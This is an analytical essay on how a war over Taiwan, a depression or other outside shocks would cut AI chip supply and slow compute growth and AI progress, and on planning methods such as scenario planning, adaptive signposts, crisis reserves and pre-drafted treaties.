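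Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* names Intel and Samsung as the main fallbacks. Both have advanced factories, and Intel also does some advanced packaging. But Samsung has only 8.1% of the foundry market, compared with TSMC's 67.6%, according to *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025), and Intel has mostly made its own processors. Neither could simply take over Nvidia's orders, because engineers have to redesign a chip before a different company can make it. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, has 5.5% of the market, but it uses less advanced methods and would be unlikely to supply American companies during a war.

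TSMC's Arizona site can already make the logic for Nvidia's chips. TSMC expected the site's output to grow 1.8-fold in 2026, with yields similar to those in Taiwan, according to Newswav's *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030*. The trade publication Capacity reports that TSMC aims to start advanced packaging there before 2029.

American targets are more ambitious. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that his administration aims to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips at home by the end of his term, a goal Taiwan calls impossible. Under a 2024 plan described by Michigan Public (2025), Arizona would make about a fifth of the world's most advanced chips by 2030, which would still leave most production in Taiwan.

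### Twenty months or fifteen years

The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two estimates of how long a recovery would take. In one, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A rival could match TSMC's best process in one factory long before anyone had replaced all of Taiwan's factories, suppliers and engineers. Even in peacetime and with its own engineers, TSMC took nearly five years to get its first Arizona factory from announcement to production.

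Twenty months might be enough to expand existing plants and packaging lines, but not to replace Taiwan's chip production. Fifteen years at the level of the early 2000s seems too pessimistic, because the United States and South Korea already make advanced chips. Output would more plausibly return to its pre-war level in about five years, provided that many of TSMC's engineers could work elsewhere.

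### Quarantine, blockade, invasion and settlement

China could put pressure on Taiwan without invading. It could restrict trade with the island through a quarantine, enforced by its coast guard and other law-enforcement agencies, or through a blockade, enforced by its armed forces. Radio Free Asia's *China unlikely to invade Taiwan in next 5 years* reports on a January 2024 survey in which experts thought China was capable of both and said a quarantine could lead to a blockade or an invasion.

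The table gives the likely effect of each on chip production, judging by what the factories need.

| Scenario | Chip output at the time | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Close to normal if fuel and materials get through | Recovers within weeks |
| Blockade | Falls sharply as fuel and materials run out | Recovers over months if the factories are intact |
| Invasion | Probably stops | Takes years to replace |
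| Negotiated settlement | Continues | Continues, but China may get more of the chips or technology |

Chips are light and valuable enough to leave by air, so closing the ports would hurt the factories mainly by cutting off imports. The German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan* describes a hypothetical quarantine of the main ports that lasts several weeks, during which American warships escort merchant ships through without incident. Such a quarantine might hardly affect AI companies. A full blockade would be much worse, because Taiwan stores little gas for its power stations. Rationing might keep the factories running for a while, but a long blockade would stop most production. Chips take months to make, so a factory that restarted with new wafers would have little to ship at first.

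In an invasion, fighting could destroy the factories, or the Taiwanese could disable them. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, doubt that Taiwan would blow up the factories. Threatening to do so would do little to deter China, which wants the island mainly for political reasons, and carrying out the threat could damage Taiwanese morale. They consider sabotage of essential equipment more credible. Evacuating key engineers would also deny China their knowledge, but someone would have to identify them and get them out in time.

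China would struggle to run captured chip factories even if nobody sabotaged them. The most advanced chip-printing machines come from ASML, which is not allowed to sell them to China. They might not work properly for even a day without constant attention from skilled staff.

A settlement could instead increase China's chip supply. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that China might use a blockade or seize outlying islands to win concessions, such as looser export controls or access to the technology of TSMC or ASML. A government that saw little importance in advanced AI might grant these for little in return. Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, describe a more extreme outcome in which China takes political control of Taiwan by threats or limited force and keeps the chip industry running. They expect fighting or an allied embargo to disrupt chip supplies far more than the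 pandemic did, and think the economic loss could match that of the Second World War.

### How likely a war is

In November 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a 40% chance of a full blockade before 2030 and a 70% chance before 2035, based on 90 forecasters. The figures appeared beside an invasion question set by casens (2022). *Taiwan war timelines* reports odds from Manifold, where people bet with play money, of a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance before 2030. It gives President Xi Jinping's age as 72, so it dates from between June 2025 and June 2026. Its author had bet that 22% was too high.

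Official American assessments in 2026 support that bet. In March, US intelligence agencies judged that China had no plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026). On 1 October, The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027* (2026) reported that American officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely. Xi had told the armed forces to be ready by 2027, but an anti-corruption campaign had delayed their preparations. Beijing also wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government.

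The campaign has left China's Central Military Commission with only two active members, including Xi, down from seven. In *Where There Is No Will*, Hõbepappel (2026) thinks an attack is unlikely in these circumstances but raises a more worrying possibility, that Xi removed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an immediate attack infeasible and preferred to prepare for 2035.

The officials expect the risk to rise in 2028 if Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party wins again, especially if President Lai Ching-te is re-elected. *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that the party made large gains in local elections but failed to unseat opposition incumbents in key cities. Local results are a weak guide to presidential elections, since the party did badly in the 2022 local elections and still won the presidency in 2024.

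Manifold's odds imply about a 19% chance that China will invade Taiwan in 2028 or 2029 if it has not done so by the end of 2027. If we lower the chance of an invasion before 2028 to 2% to reflect the newer assessments, and leave the later risk unchanged, the total chance before 2030 falls from 37% to about 21%. That is still high for an event that could stop most production of AI chips.

### Two years without Taiwan's chips

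In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Suppose that it had always grown at this rate and that nobody had retired any chips. If last year's output was 100 units, the year before's was 40, the one before that 16, and so on. The compute stock is the sum of all these:

100 + 40 + 16 + … = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 167

If the trend continued, next year's output would be 250 units, and the stock would grow by 150%. This agrees well with Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. If a war instead cut output to a tenth of last year's, or 10 units, the stock would grow by only 6%.

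| | Output on trend | Stock on trend | Output in a war | Stock in a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year before the war | 100 | 167 | 100 | 167 |
| First year | 250 | 417 | 10 | 177 |
| Second year | 625 | 1,042 | 10 | 187 |

After two years, the stock would be 12% larger than before the war. At its pre-war growth rate, it would have reached that size in about six weeks, so the war would have set it back by nearly two years.

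The size of the cut matters less than how long it lasts. If output fell by half, the stock would be about 1.5 years behind the trend after two years. Even if output stayed at 100 units a year, the stock would be more than a year behind, because the trend depends on output growing sharply every year. If output returned to 100 units in the third year, the stock would still fall further behind, to about 2.4 years.

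How much the war would reduce the stock of compute depends on the growth assumed without it. If compute would otherwise have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, the stock after two years would be less than a fifth of what it would have been without the war. If shortages of memory or electricity would have slowed growth in output to a factor of 1.5 a year anyway, starting from the same stock, the fraction would be about a third. The delay would still be nearly two years.

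If owners retired a tenth of the stock each year, it would shrink by about 4% in the first year of the war instead of growing slightly. But they would probably keep old chips longer in a shortage. Chips that had already left Taiwan would also keep reaching data centres for a few weeks, making the first year slightly better than the example suggests.

AI could still improve through better algorithms. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, though cheaper computing accounts for part of this. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 about the arrival of superhuman AI, attributes about half of past AI progress to algorithms. If that half continued at its usual pace, AI would still make roughly one year's worth of normal progress during two years of war.

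Algorithms might improve more slowly than that, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and would be sharing an almost fixed stock of it with a growing number of customers. But scarcity can also encourage efficiency, as the slower links between DeepSeek's chips did.

### Whether it would be an outside shock

*Taiwan war timelines* argues that AI forecasters wrongly assume a war over Taiwan would be about AI. In *AI 2027*, China considers an invasion or blockade only in response to America's lead in compute. In another scenario, China blockades Taiwan only after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI development, and not until 2034.

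The essay points out that China has reasons to act against Taiwan that are unrelated to AI. Xi would probably like to take Taiwan in his lifetime, and a shrinking workforce and slower growth may weaken China relative to the United States. War could therefore come before either government takes seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Forecasters can reasonably leave such a war out of their models, but the essay argues that they should say so and estimate how likely the war is.

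The Council on Foreign Relations also doubts that Beijing wants Taiwan for its chip factories. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than modern AI, and Chinese regulators are considering a ban on local companies using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for advanced chips. Beijing would have little reason to consider such a ban if it wanted Taiwan for the factories.

But China might want to deprive the United States of those factories even if it could not use them itself. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that AI could make war more likely in this way. Taiwan's chip industry has been called a "silicon shield" because China would suffer if an attack destroyed it. Export controls weaken the shield by cutting China off from the best chips, and a Chinese ban on using TSMC would weaken it further. If Chinese leaders believed that the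 United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, they might see stopping Taiwan's production as a way to catch up.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Once it did, an attack would do less damage to American AI, so China would have a reason to act before then. They still expect politics to matter most in China's decision, and say it is unclear whether Xi thinks AGI is near.

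In October 2026, American officials attributed the delay they expected to military readiness and Taiwan's election, not AI. A war in the next few years would therefore probably be caused mainly by factors other than AI, though AI could affect when it began. AI would become a larger cause if Chinese leaders started to treat American AI as an urgent threat.

The sooner AGI arrives, the less time there is for a war to happen first. Manifold's odds imply a risk of invasion of roughly 10% a year for 2028 and 2029. If the risk were 10% every year from 2028, the chance of an invasion before AGI would be 10% for AGI arriving at the end of 2028 and about 52% for AGI arriving at the end of 2034. The essay accepts that people who are confident of very advanced AI before 2030 should give its argument less weight, and AI's rapid progress in 2026 makes that view more plausible. But if Powers-Riggs and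 Bresnick are right, the yearly risk could rise as AGI approached, so a short timeline would reduce the danger less than this calculation suggests.

### Who would lead afterwards

In a war over Taiwan, both the United States and China would lose chip supplies. *Taiwan war timelines* tentatively suggests that the United States could keep much of its advantage over China, because China also depends on Taiwan and would lose both legal imports and many smuggled chips. The United States would still have TSMC's plants in Arizona and Intel's own plants.

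*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* simulates a worse outcome for the Americans. It starts from the compute that *AI 2027* gives two fictional companies, one American and one Chinese. The American company has about nine times as much in May 2025. The simulation then adds up each company's computing month by month. With an invasion in November 2026, the two totals are equal after 41 months, even though the American company takes over its rivals' chips.

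That result depends on an unrealistic assumption. In the simulation, the American company's supply of new chips falls by a factor of 18, while the Chinese company's compute keeps growing about fivefold a year. Yet the post says an invasion would leave both countries with only domestic chips.

Production figures favour the United States. Even if war cut Nvidia's 2026 output to a tenth and did not affect Huawei's, Nvidia would still produce about 2.6 times as much computing power as Huawei. Huawei would also be short of memory, and Chinese companies would start the war with a much smaller stock of computing power. China would need a large increase in production, or control of working Taiwanese factories, to overtake the United States in computing power within a few years.

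A lead in compute might matter less if neither side could add much more compute. The best Chinese models are only months behind, and better algorithms could close that gap without many new chips. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* notes that an end to trade between the two countries could cause an economic crisis that held back AI in both. The harm could be unequal, because American AI companies depend heavily on private investors, who might withdraw, whereas China's government could direct money to its laboratories.

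### Safety research in wartime

Another commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* worries about the two countries having similar amounts of compute. A developer that is six months ahead can spend some of that time investigating a dangerous model without losing first place. If the war removed the lead, either side would fall behind by pausing to investigate, so both might continue with a model they did not trust.

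*Taiwan war timelines* also warns that if governments recognised the importance of AGI during the fighting, they might move research into secret military projects and attack each other's chip factories and data centres. This would leave little room for safety research or cooperation, though enough sabotage could delay AGI considerably.

How much such a delay would help depends on who could use it. Secrecy might protect dangerous models from theft, and it would not necessarily end safety research, since a military project also needs AI that follows orders. But outside researchers would find it harder to examine the models or publish their findings. Wartime leaders might also resist limits on how they use AI, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic even before the Iran war began.

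International cooperation would probably suffer first. In May 2026 the United States and China agreed that AI safety measures were important, and they planned their first official talks on AI for September. Such talks would be unlikely to continue if the two countries were at war, and they would be difficult even if the United States only sent Taiwan weapons.

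## How AI strategy can plan for shocks from elsewhere

A war over Taiwan is only one of the shocks that could interrupt AI development. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chances that a war, a pandemic or a depression would delay transformative AGI beyond 2042. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

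| Shock | Chance of the shock within 20 years | Chance that it delays AGI beyond 2042 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe war | 40% | 30% |
| Pandemic that kills at least 1% of humanity | about 20% | 10% |
| Depression | 10% | 5% |

The chances of avoiding each delay are 70%, 90% and 95%. Multiplying them gives about a 60% chance of avoiding all three, and so a 40% chance of at least one delay in 20 years. If that risk is spread evenly, it is about 10% in any four years. The shocks themselves are more likely, with a 57% chance of at least one shock in 20 years, or about 15% in any four, by the same calculation on the first column.

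The war estimate is based on other people's forecasts of the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan over 15 years, which range from 36% to 71%. The depression estimate comes from a single case in about 200 years, the Great Depression, when American patent applications fell by more than 40%.

Some of the war risk comes from AI itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume a world on its way to AGI, where a country might attack a rival that was about to reach it first. Without that effect, they leaned towards 30% for an attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war, so at least three-quarters of their 40% estimate has other causes.

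The essay multiplied ten probabilities to reach a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, which now looks far too low given AI's progress since 2023. Its odds of delay also assume that AGI would arrive near the end of the 20 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to cut those odds substantially, since fewer shocks would have time to happen first. Spreading the risk evenly across those years is also artificial, because the danger around Taiwan may rise after its 2028 election.

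As a rough guide, a 10% to 15% chance of a severe disaster in four years is high enough to justify some preparation but too low to justify planning around one particular disaster. The estimate leaves out milder events, including every shock to AI between 2008 and 2026, though several of those moved a great deal of money and computing power.

### Scenario planning

Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, argues that strategists need more than forecasts, because forecasts about AI have been poor. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters only narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis. In a later tournament, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records debated for months without agreeing on how dangerous AI was. Wars and pandemics are easier to forecast because there is a record of how often they have happened, but there is no such record for the few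 years before AGI.

In scenario planning, a strategist picks a few uncertain features of the world, gives each a few possible values, and asks how a plan would do in every combination. Katzke's example combines three possible dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making it safe, giving nine scenarios. Adding a third feature with the values peace, war and depression would make 27.

The combinations matter because one feature can change the effect of another. A two-year depression delays AI companies and loses them some money if AGI is 20 years away, but it may decide which companies survive to build AGI if AGI is two years away.

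Adding features quickly produces too many scenarios to work through by hand, and Katzke puts the limit at about four to six features. Katzke describes a study of European competition law whose five features had 486 combinations, so it considered each feature separately and did not cover how they interact. Another study had 14 features and more than 15 million combinations. It used a computer to reduce these to four typical futures, but the grouping depended on expert forecasts, and scenario planning was supposed to reduce that dependence.

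Even a few scenarios can expose gaps in a plan. An AI company could ask whether it would still have enough chips to test its models for safety if it got no new chips for two years. A funder could check whether its main donors would all lose money in the same crash.

Governments have often failed to plan for shocks even when they could see trouble coming. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as examples. American leaders could foresee many of the trends behind them but mostly did not plan for the worst forms those trends could take. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about an AI emergency in which one of the participants' priorities was a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

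*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the American government set up an AI emergency unit, write plans with clear triggers and hold regular drills. Its three scenarios all begin with an AI incident, such as a foreign power stealing a model. A drill could combine that theft with a war already occupying the same officials.

### Robust decision making and adaptive plans

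Computers can test a plan against far more futures than people can discuss. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, RAND describes a method that uses computation to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts build a simple model of the problem and run each candidate plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions under which a plan fails, then change the plan and test it again.

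RAND has used the method for water supply, energy and coastal protection, according to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025). *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied it to the mix of munitions the American military should buy and found one strategy that held up across a wide range of futures.

Suppose an AI safety funder has $100 million to spend over four years and is considering keeping $20 million of it in reserve. If no crisis comes, each reserved dollar does 90% as much good as a dollar spent at once, because the work starts later, so the reserve loses the equivalent of $2 million. In a crisis, each reserved dollar does more good than usual, because strong projects have lost their other support. If it does twice as much good as a dollar spent at once, the reserve gains the equivalent of $20 million.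 Keeping the reserve is worthwhile if the chance of a crisis during the four years is above 2 ÷ (2 + 20), or about 9%.

| Good done by a reserved dollar in a crisis | Gain from the reserve | Chance of crisis needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the usual amount | $10 million | 17% |
| Twice the usual amount | $20 million | 9% |
| Three times the usual amount | $40 million | 5% |

The funder's staff can disagree about the exact odds of a crisis and still decide, as long as they agree on whether the odds are above the threshold. A chance of 10% to 15% would justify the reserve in the second and third rows but not in the first. A real study would vary many more assumptions, including how much of its value the reserve would lose in a stock market crash.

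No fixed plan works well in every scenario, so analysts often pair this method with an adaptive plan. An adaptive plan lists observable events, called "signposts", and the response to each. The table gives possible examples.

| Who plans | Signpost | Response agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Insurers stop covering ships bound for Taiwan | Postpone the next large training run and set chips aside for safety tests |
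| Safety funder | Its main donor's assets fall by a third | Pause new long-term grants and open the reserve to projects that lost other funding |
| Government | A blockade halts chip exports for two weeks | Ration computing power, with a protected share for testing AI systems |

A signpost that is too sensitive raises false alarms, which waste money and make people stop believing it, while one that is too strict gives its warning too late to be useful. Insurers, for example, might withdraw cover several times before any war began, so a company using that as a signpost would want a first response it could reverse cheaply.

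Leading AI companies already use triggers of this kind in their safety policies. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these triggers are internal and mostly concern what a company's own models can do. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans for a shared set of scenarios. The registry's staff could spot conflicts, such as two companies counting on the same spare data centre. Some filers might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

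Companies have reasons to resist filing a plan, since it limits their freedom and may reveal their strategy. Most of the benefit also goes to others, which is why Mengesha expects companies to underinvest in preparation. A government would therefore probably have to reward good plans, for example with public contracts.

### Portfolios and a standing team

A funder or government can also support several strategies that would each fail in different circumstances. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) gives a reason to do so, concluding that public policy cannot depend on a single forecast of AI progress to 2030.

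Suppose one strategy would work in half of all plausible futures. A second strategy that also works in half of them adds nothing if the two succeed and fail together. If their successes are unrelated, at least one works in 75% of futures. If each works exactly where the other fails, one of them always works. A funder should therefore ask what would make its projects fail at the same time. Ten groups lobbying the same government may be a less varied portfolio than two groups, one lobbying and the other building tools to inspect data centres.

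Spreading money thinly across a portfolio can leave every project too small to succeed, which is a bigger problem for small funders than for governments. Small funders can get some of the protection of a portfolio by each specialising in a different strategy, if they know what the others are doing.

Marie Davidsen Buhl, writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, proposed a team to help the whole AI safety field plan for major changes over about five years. The team would work out how organisations should respond, compare this with what they would actually do, and run simulation exercises for their leaders. Her examples include a war between the United States and China, strong evidence that AGI is less than a year away, and a political change that leaves Washington unable to regulate AI. In a pilot, two people would study one scenario for a month, costing about $16,000 in salaries.

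Once the team had earned trust, it might also manage money reserved for crises or organise "reservists", people who would leave their usual work in an emergency. Buhl was cautious about this part. An earlier project, ALERT, tried to build such a force in 2022 but never got started, and its funding went to another group. It is hard to define in advance when to call up reservists and to get busy organisations to commit to a joint response.

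Buhl also gave reasons to doubt the main proposal. The people best able to run the team might do more good working directly on AI policy, and the team might find little new because so many others had already thought about strategy. Its reports could leak sensitive information or persuade people to do something harmful. Buhl had spent only about 20 hours on the research and described herself as moderately excited about the idea.

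Because the pilot is cheap, these doubts are better reasons to try it than to reject it. One month would show whether the team could tell organisations anything they did not already know. The reserve is harder to judge, although the failure of FTX's Future Fund showed how quickly researchers can need replacement money. Money is also easier to keep in reserve than people, who would need regular practice and an employer willing to release them.

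### A pause treaty in peace, war and depression

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* explains that the campaign group Pause AI wants an international pause on AI development, enforced by a treaty that China would also sign. Such a treaty is a good test of these planning methods because its prospects depend heavily on events outside AI.

| | Peace | War between the US and China | Depression |
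|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement | Low, but leaders can negotiate | Almost none during the fighting | Uncertain |
| Checking compliance | Inspectors could visit data centres and count chips | Neither side would admit inspectors | Possible, but chips from bankrupt companies would be harder to trace |
| Most useful work | Negotiate and test inspection methods | Keep drafts and expert contacts alive for a ceasefire | Protect the inspectors' budget and record chip sales |

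A depression could make governments more or less willing to pause AI development. AI companies would have less money for lobbying, and they would lose less from a pause because they would have fewer large projects to give up. Ministers facing high unemployment might also fear that AI would destroy more jobs, but they might instead see it as their best hope of economic growth.

The kind of war matters too. The Iran war left the United States and China room to discuss AI safety, but a war over Taiwan very probably would not. A Taiwan war would also slow AI development for a time, but the slowdown would not give either side any assurance about what the other was doing.

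Some of the work is useful in all three cases. Governments could use methods for counting chips to enforce export controls even if they never agreed to a pause, and a draft treaty takes little effort to keep. But a campaign that puts all its resources into getting signatures next year does well only in peacetime. An adaptive campaign would build the inspection tools first, press for signatures when relations between the two countries improved, and focus on keeping experts in contact when relations worsened.

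### Whether crises make rules possible

A crisis could suddenly make governments willing to sign an AI treaty they would reject today, which strengthens the case for drafting one now. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to be the most likely route to binding international rules on AI. They argue that officials in a crisis have no time to negotiate from scratch and should have "off-the-shelf" texts ready. Governments would settle the main obligations beforehand, write the rest in sections they could adapt to the crisis, and rely on existing bodies for enforcement.

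One proposed model for drafting policy early is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. American officials had a full draft years before other governments were ready to agree. This is good evidence for drafting early but provides little evidence about crises, since the deal followed years of ordinary diplomacy. The American CHIPS Act is a closer example, since a draft already existed when the chip shortage helped it pass.

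Wilkinson and colleagues also consider which crises produce lasting rules. They think the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded because all the major economies suffered, experts understood the cause, capable institutions already existed, and a few officials had the authority to act quickly. COVID-19 did at least as much harm but did not meet these conditions. Governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate.

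That work is about crises that AI causes, and outside shocks look less promising. A war over Taiwan would hurt the United States and China in different ways and give each an enemy to blame. A worldwide financial crash would do better on the four tests, and the Financial Stability Board could coordinate part of the response. But governments would reform banking first, so advocates of AI rules would need a draft that addressed the crisis at hand, such as a law on who takes charge of a dangerous model when its developer goes bankrupt.

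Crises also encourage haste. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, giving officials surveillance powers they had wanted for years. Anyone can keep a draft ready, including people who want fewer limits on governments or companies. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that emergency powers can be abused and recommend judicial limits and transparency for any that are granted. They also warn that countries left out of the negotiations may have rules imposed on them, as happened to many poorer countries after 2008.

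Drafting rules before a crisis is a reasonable answer to haste, because it gives critics time to find faults, but it does less to address secrecy. A government at war could classify its AI projects and ignore a treaty that depended on inspections, however well written. Drafts are therefore likely to be more useful after a financial crisis or a war than during the fighting. Expiry dates would also help by forcing lawmakers to reconsider emergency rules when they were no longer in a hurry.

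### Whether a slower AI would be a safer one

Some people think a shock that slows AI could also give us more time to make it safe. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, which a blogger called Yitz published in April 2025, describes how this might happen. It keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but changes the politics. A trade war turns into a depression, and many AI companies fail. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. The American president then limits how many chips the leading AI company can use for itself.

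In Yitz's scenario, replacement chip factories will take more than four years to build, and AI progress is very slow by the end of 2027. Safety campaigners hope to persuade two world leaders to limit new chip factories until researchers know how to make AI safe. Yitz did not consider this the most likely future and called the scenario's title partly a joke.

Neither the depression nor the invasion in the scenario had happened by early December 2026. The *AI 2027* team had invited alternative scenarios, and a commenter for the team called this one the best so far but said it ended too soon, without showing what happened when AGI arrived. Another commenter expected both countries to have similarly unsafe models by 2030 or earlier, with neither able to slow down.

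How much time a chip shortage would buy depends on whether algorithms keep improving without new chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled this. They measured progress by "time horizon", the length of software task that AI agents complete half the time, judged by how long a person would need. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, *A*, which improves at a rate proportional to:

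*A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

*E* is the compute used for experiments, *λ* is how much extra experiments help, and *β* is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times that of *E*. Both sources of progress then depend on compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues calculated that agents would be able to complete month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

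The researchers tested one part of the model on two families of language models, each trained in several sizes with the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, as the model predicts. They do not consider this result decisive because it comes from only two families and the line flattens slightly at the top.

If a war over Taiwan cut the growth of the world's compute stock from 150% a year to 6%, progress under their rule would slow to about 6% of its normal pace. Two years of war would then bring about six weeks' worth of normal progress. If algorithms instead kept supplying their usual half of progress, those two years would bring about a year's worth. The actual amount would probably fall between these, because the rule describes gradual changes. After a sudden stop, researchers could still find better algorithms with a fixed amount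 of compute, though more and more slowly.

The model also assumes that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress. If AI systems could improve algorithms quickly without much more compute, a chip shortage would delay progress less. This matters for Yitz's scenario, in which China already has an AI model somewhat better than its developer's best human researcher when progress slows. Researchers there think AI could still become about 100 times more efficient. If efficiency grew 3.5-fold each year, roughly the past rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, developers would achieve that gain in less than four years, before the new factories opened. If efficiency only doubled each year, they would need nearly seven years.

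Progress could also jump when the shock ended. Some people worry about a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep improving during a pause in AI research and developers can suddenly train much larger models afterwards. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger, found few similar cases. Land speed records partly caught up with their earlier trend after an interruption, but the faster progress did not last. A reader replied on the website of AI Impacts, a research group, that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself. Progress in AI may be limited mainly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

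That worry fits a depression better than a war over Taiwan. In a depression, chip designers could keep improving chips that AI companies could not afford. In a war, few new chips would be available, but algorithms could keep improving. If algorithms doubled in efficiency in each of two years of shortage, the first chips from a new factory would do four times as much as the same chips did before the war.

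Extra time also helps little if the people working on safety lose their funding. Suppose the field does 100 units of safety work a year and has four years before a dangerous system arrives, enough for 400 units. A shock then delays the system by a year but cuts safety funding by a third for two years. The field now completes about 433 units in five years, which is 8% more work in 25% more time. If the delay were shorter than eight months, the field would complete less work than it would have without the shock.

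A chip shortage that left donors' money intact would help safety research more than a crash in AI shares that delayed AI by the same amount.
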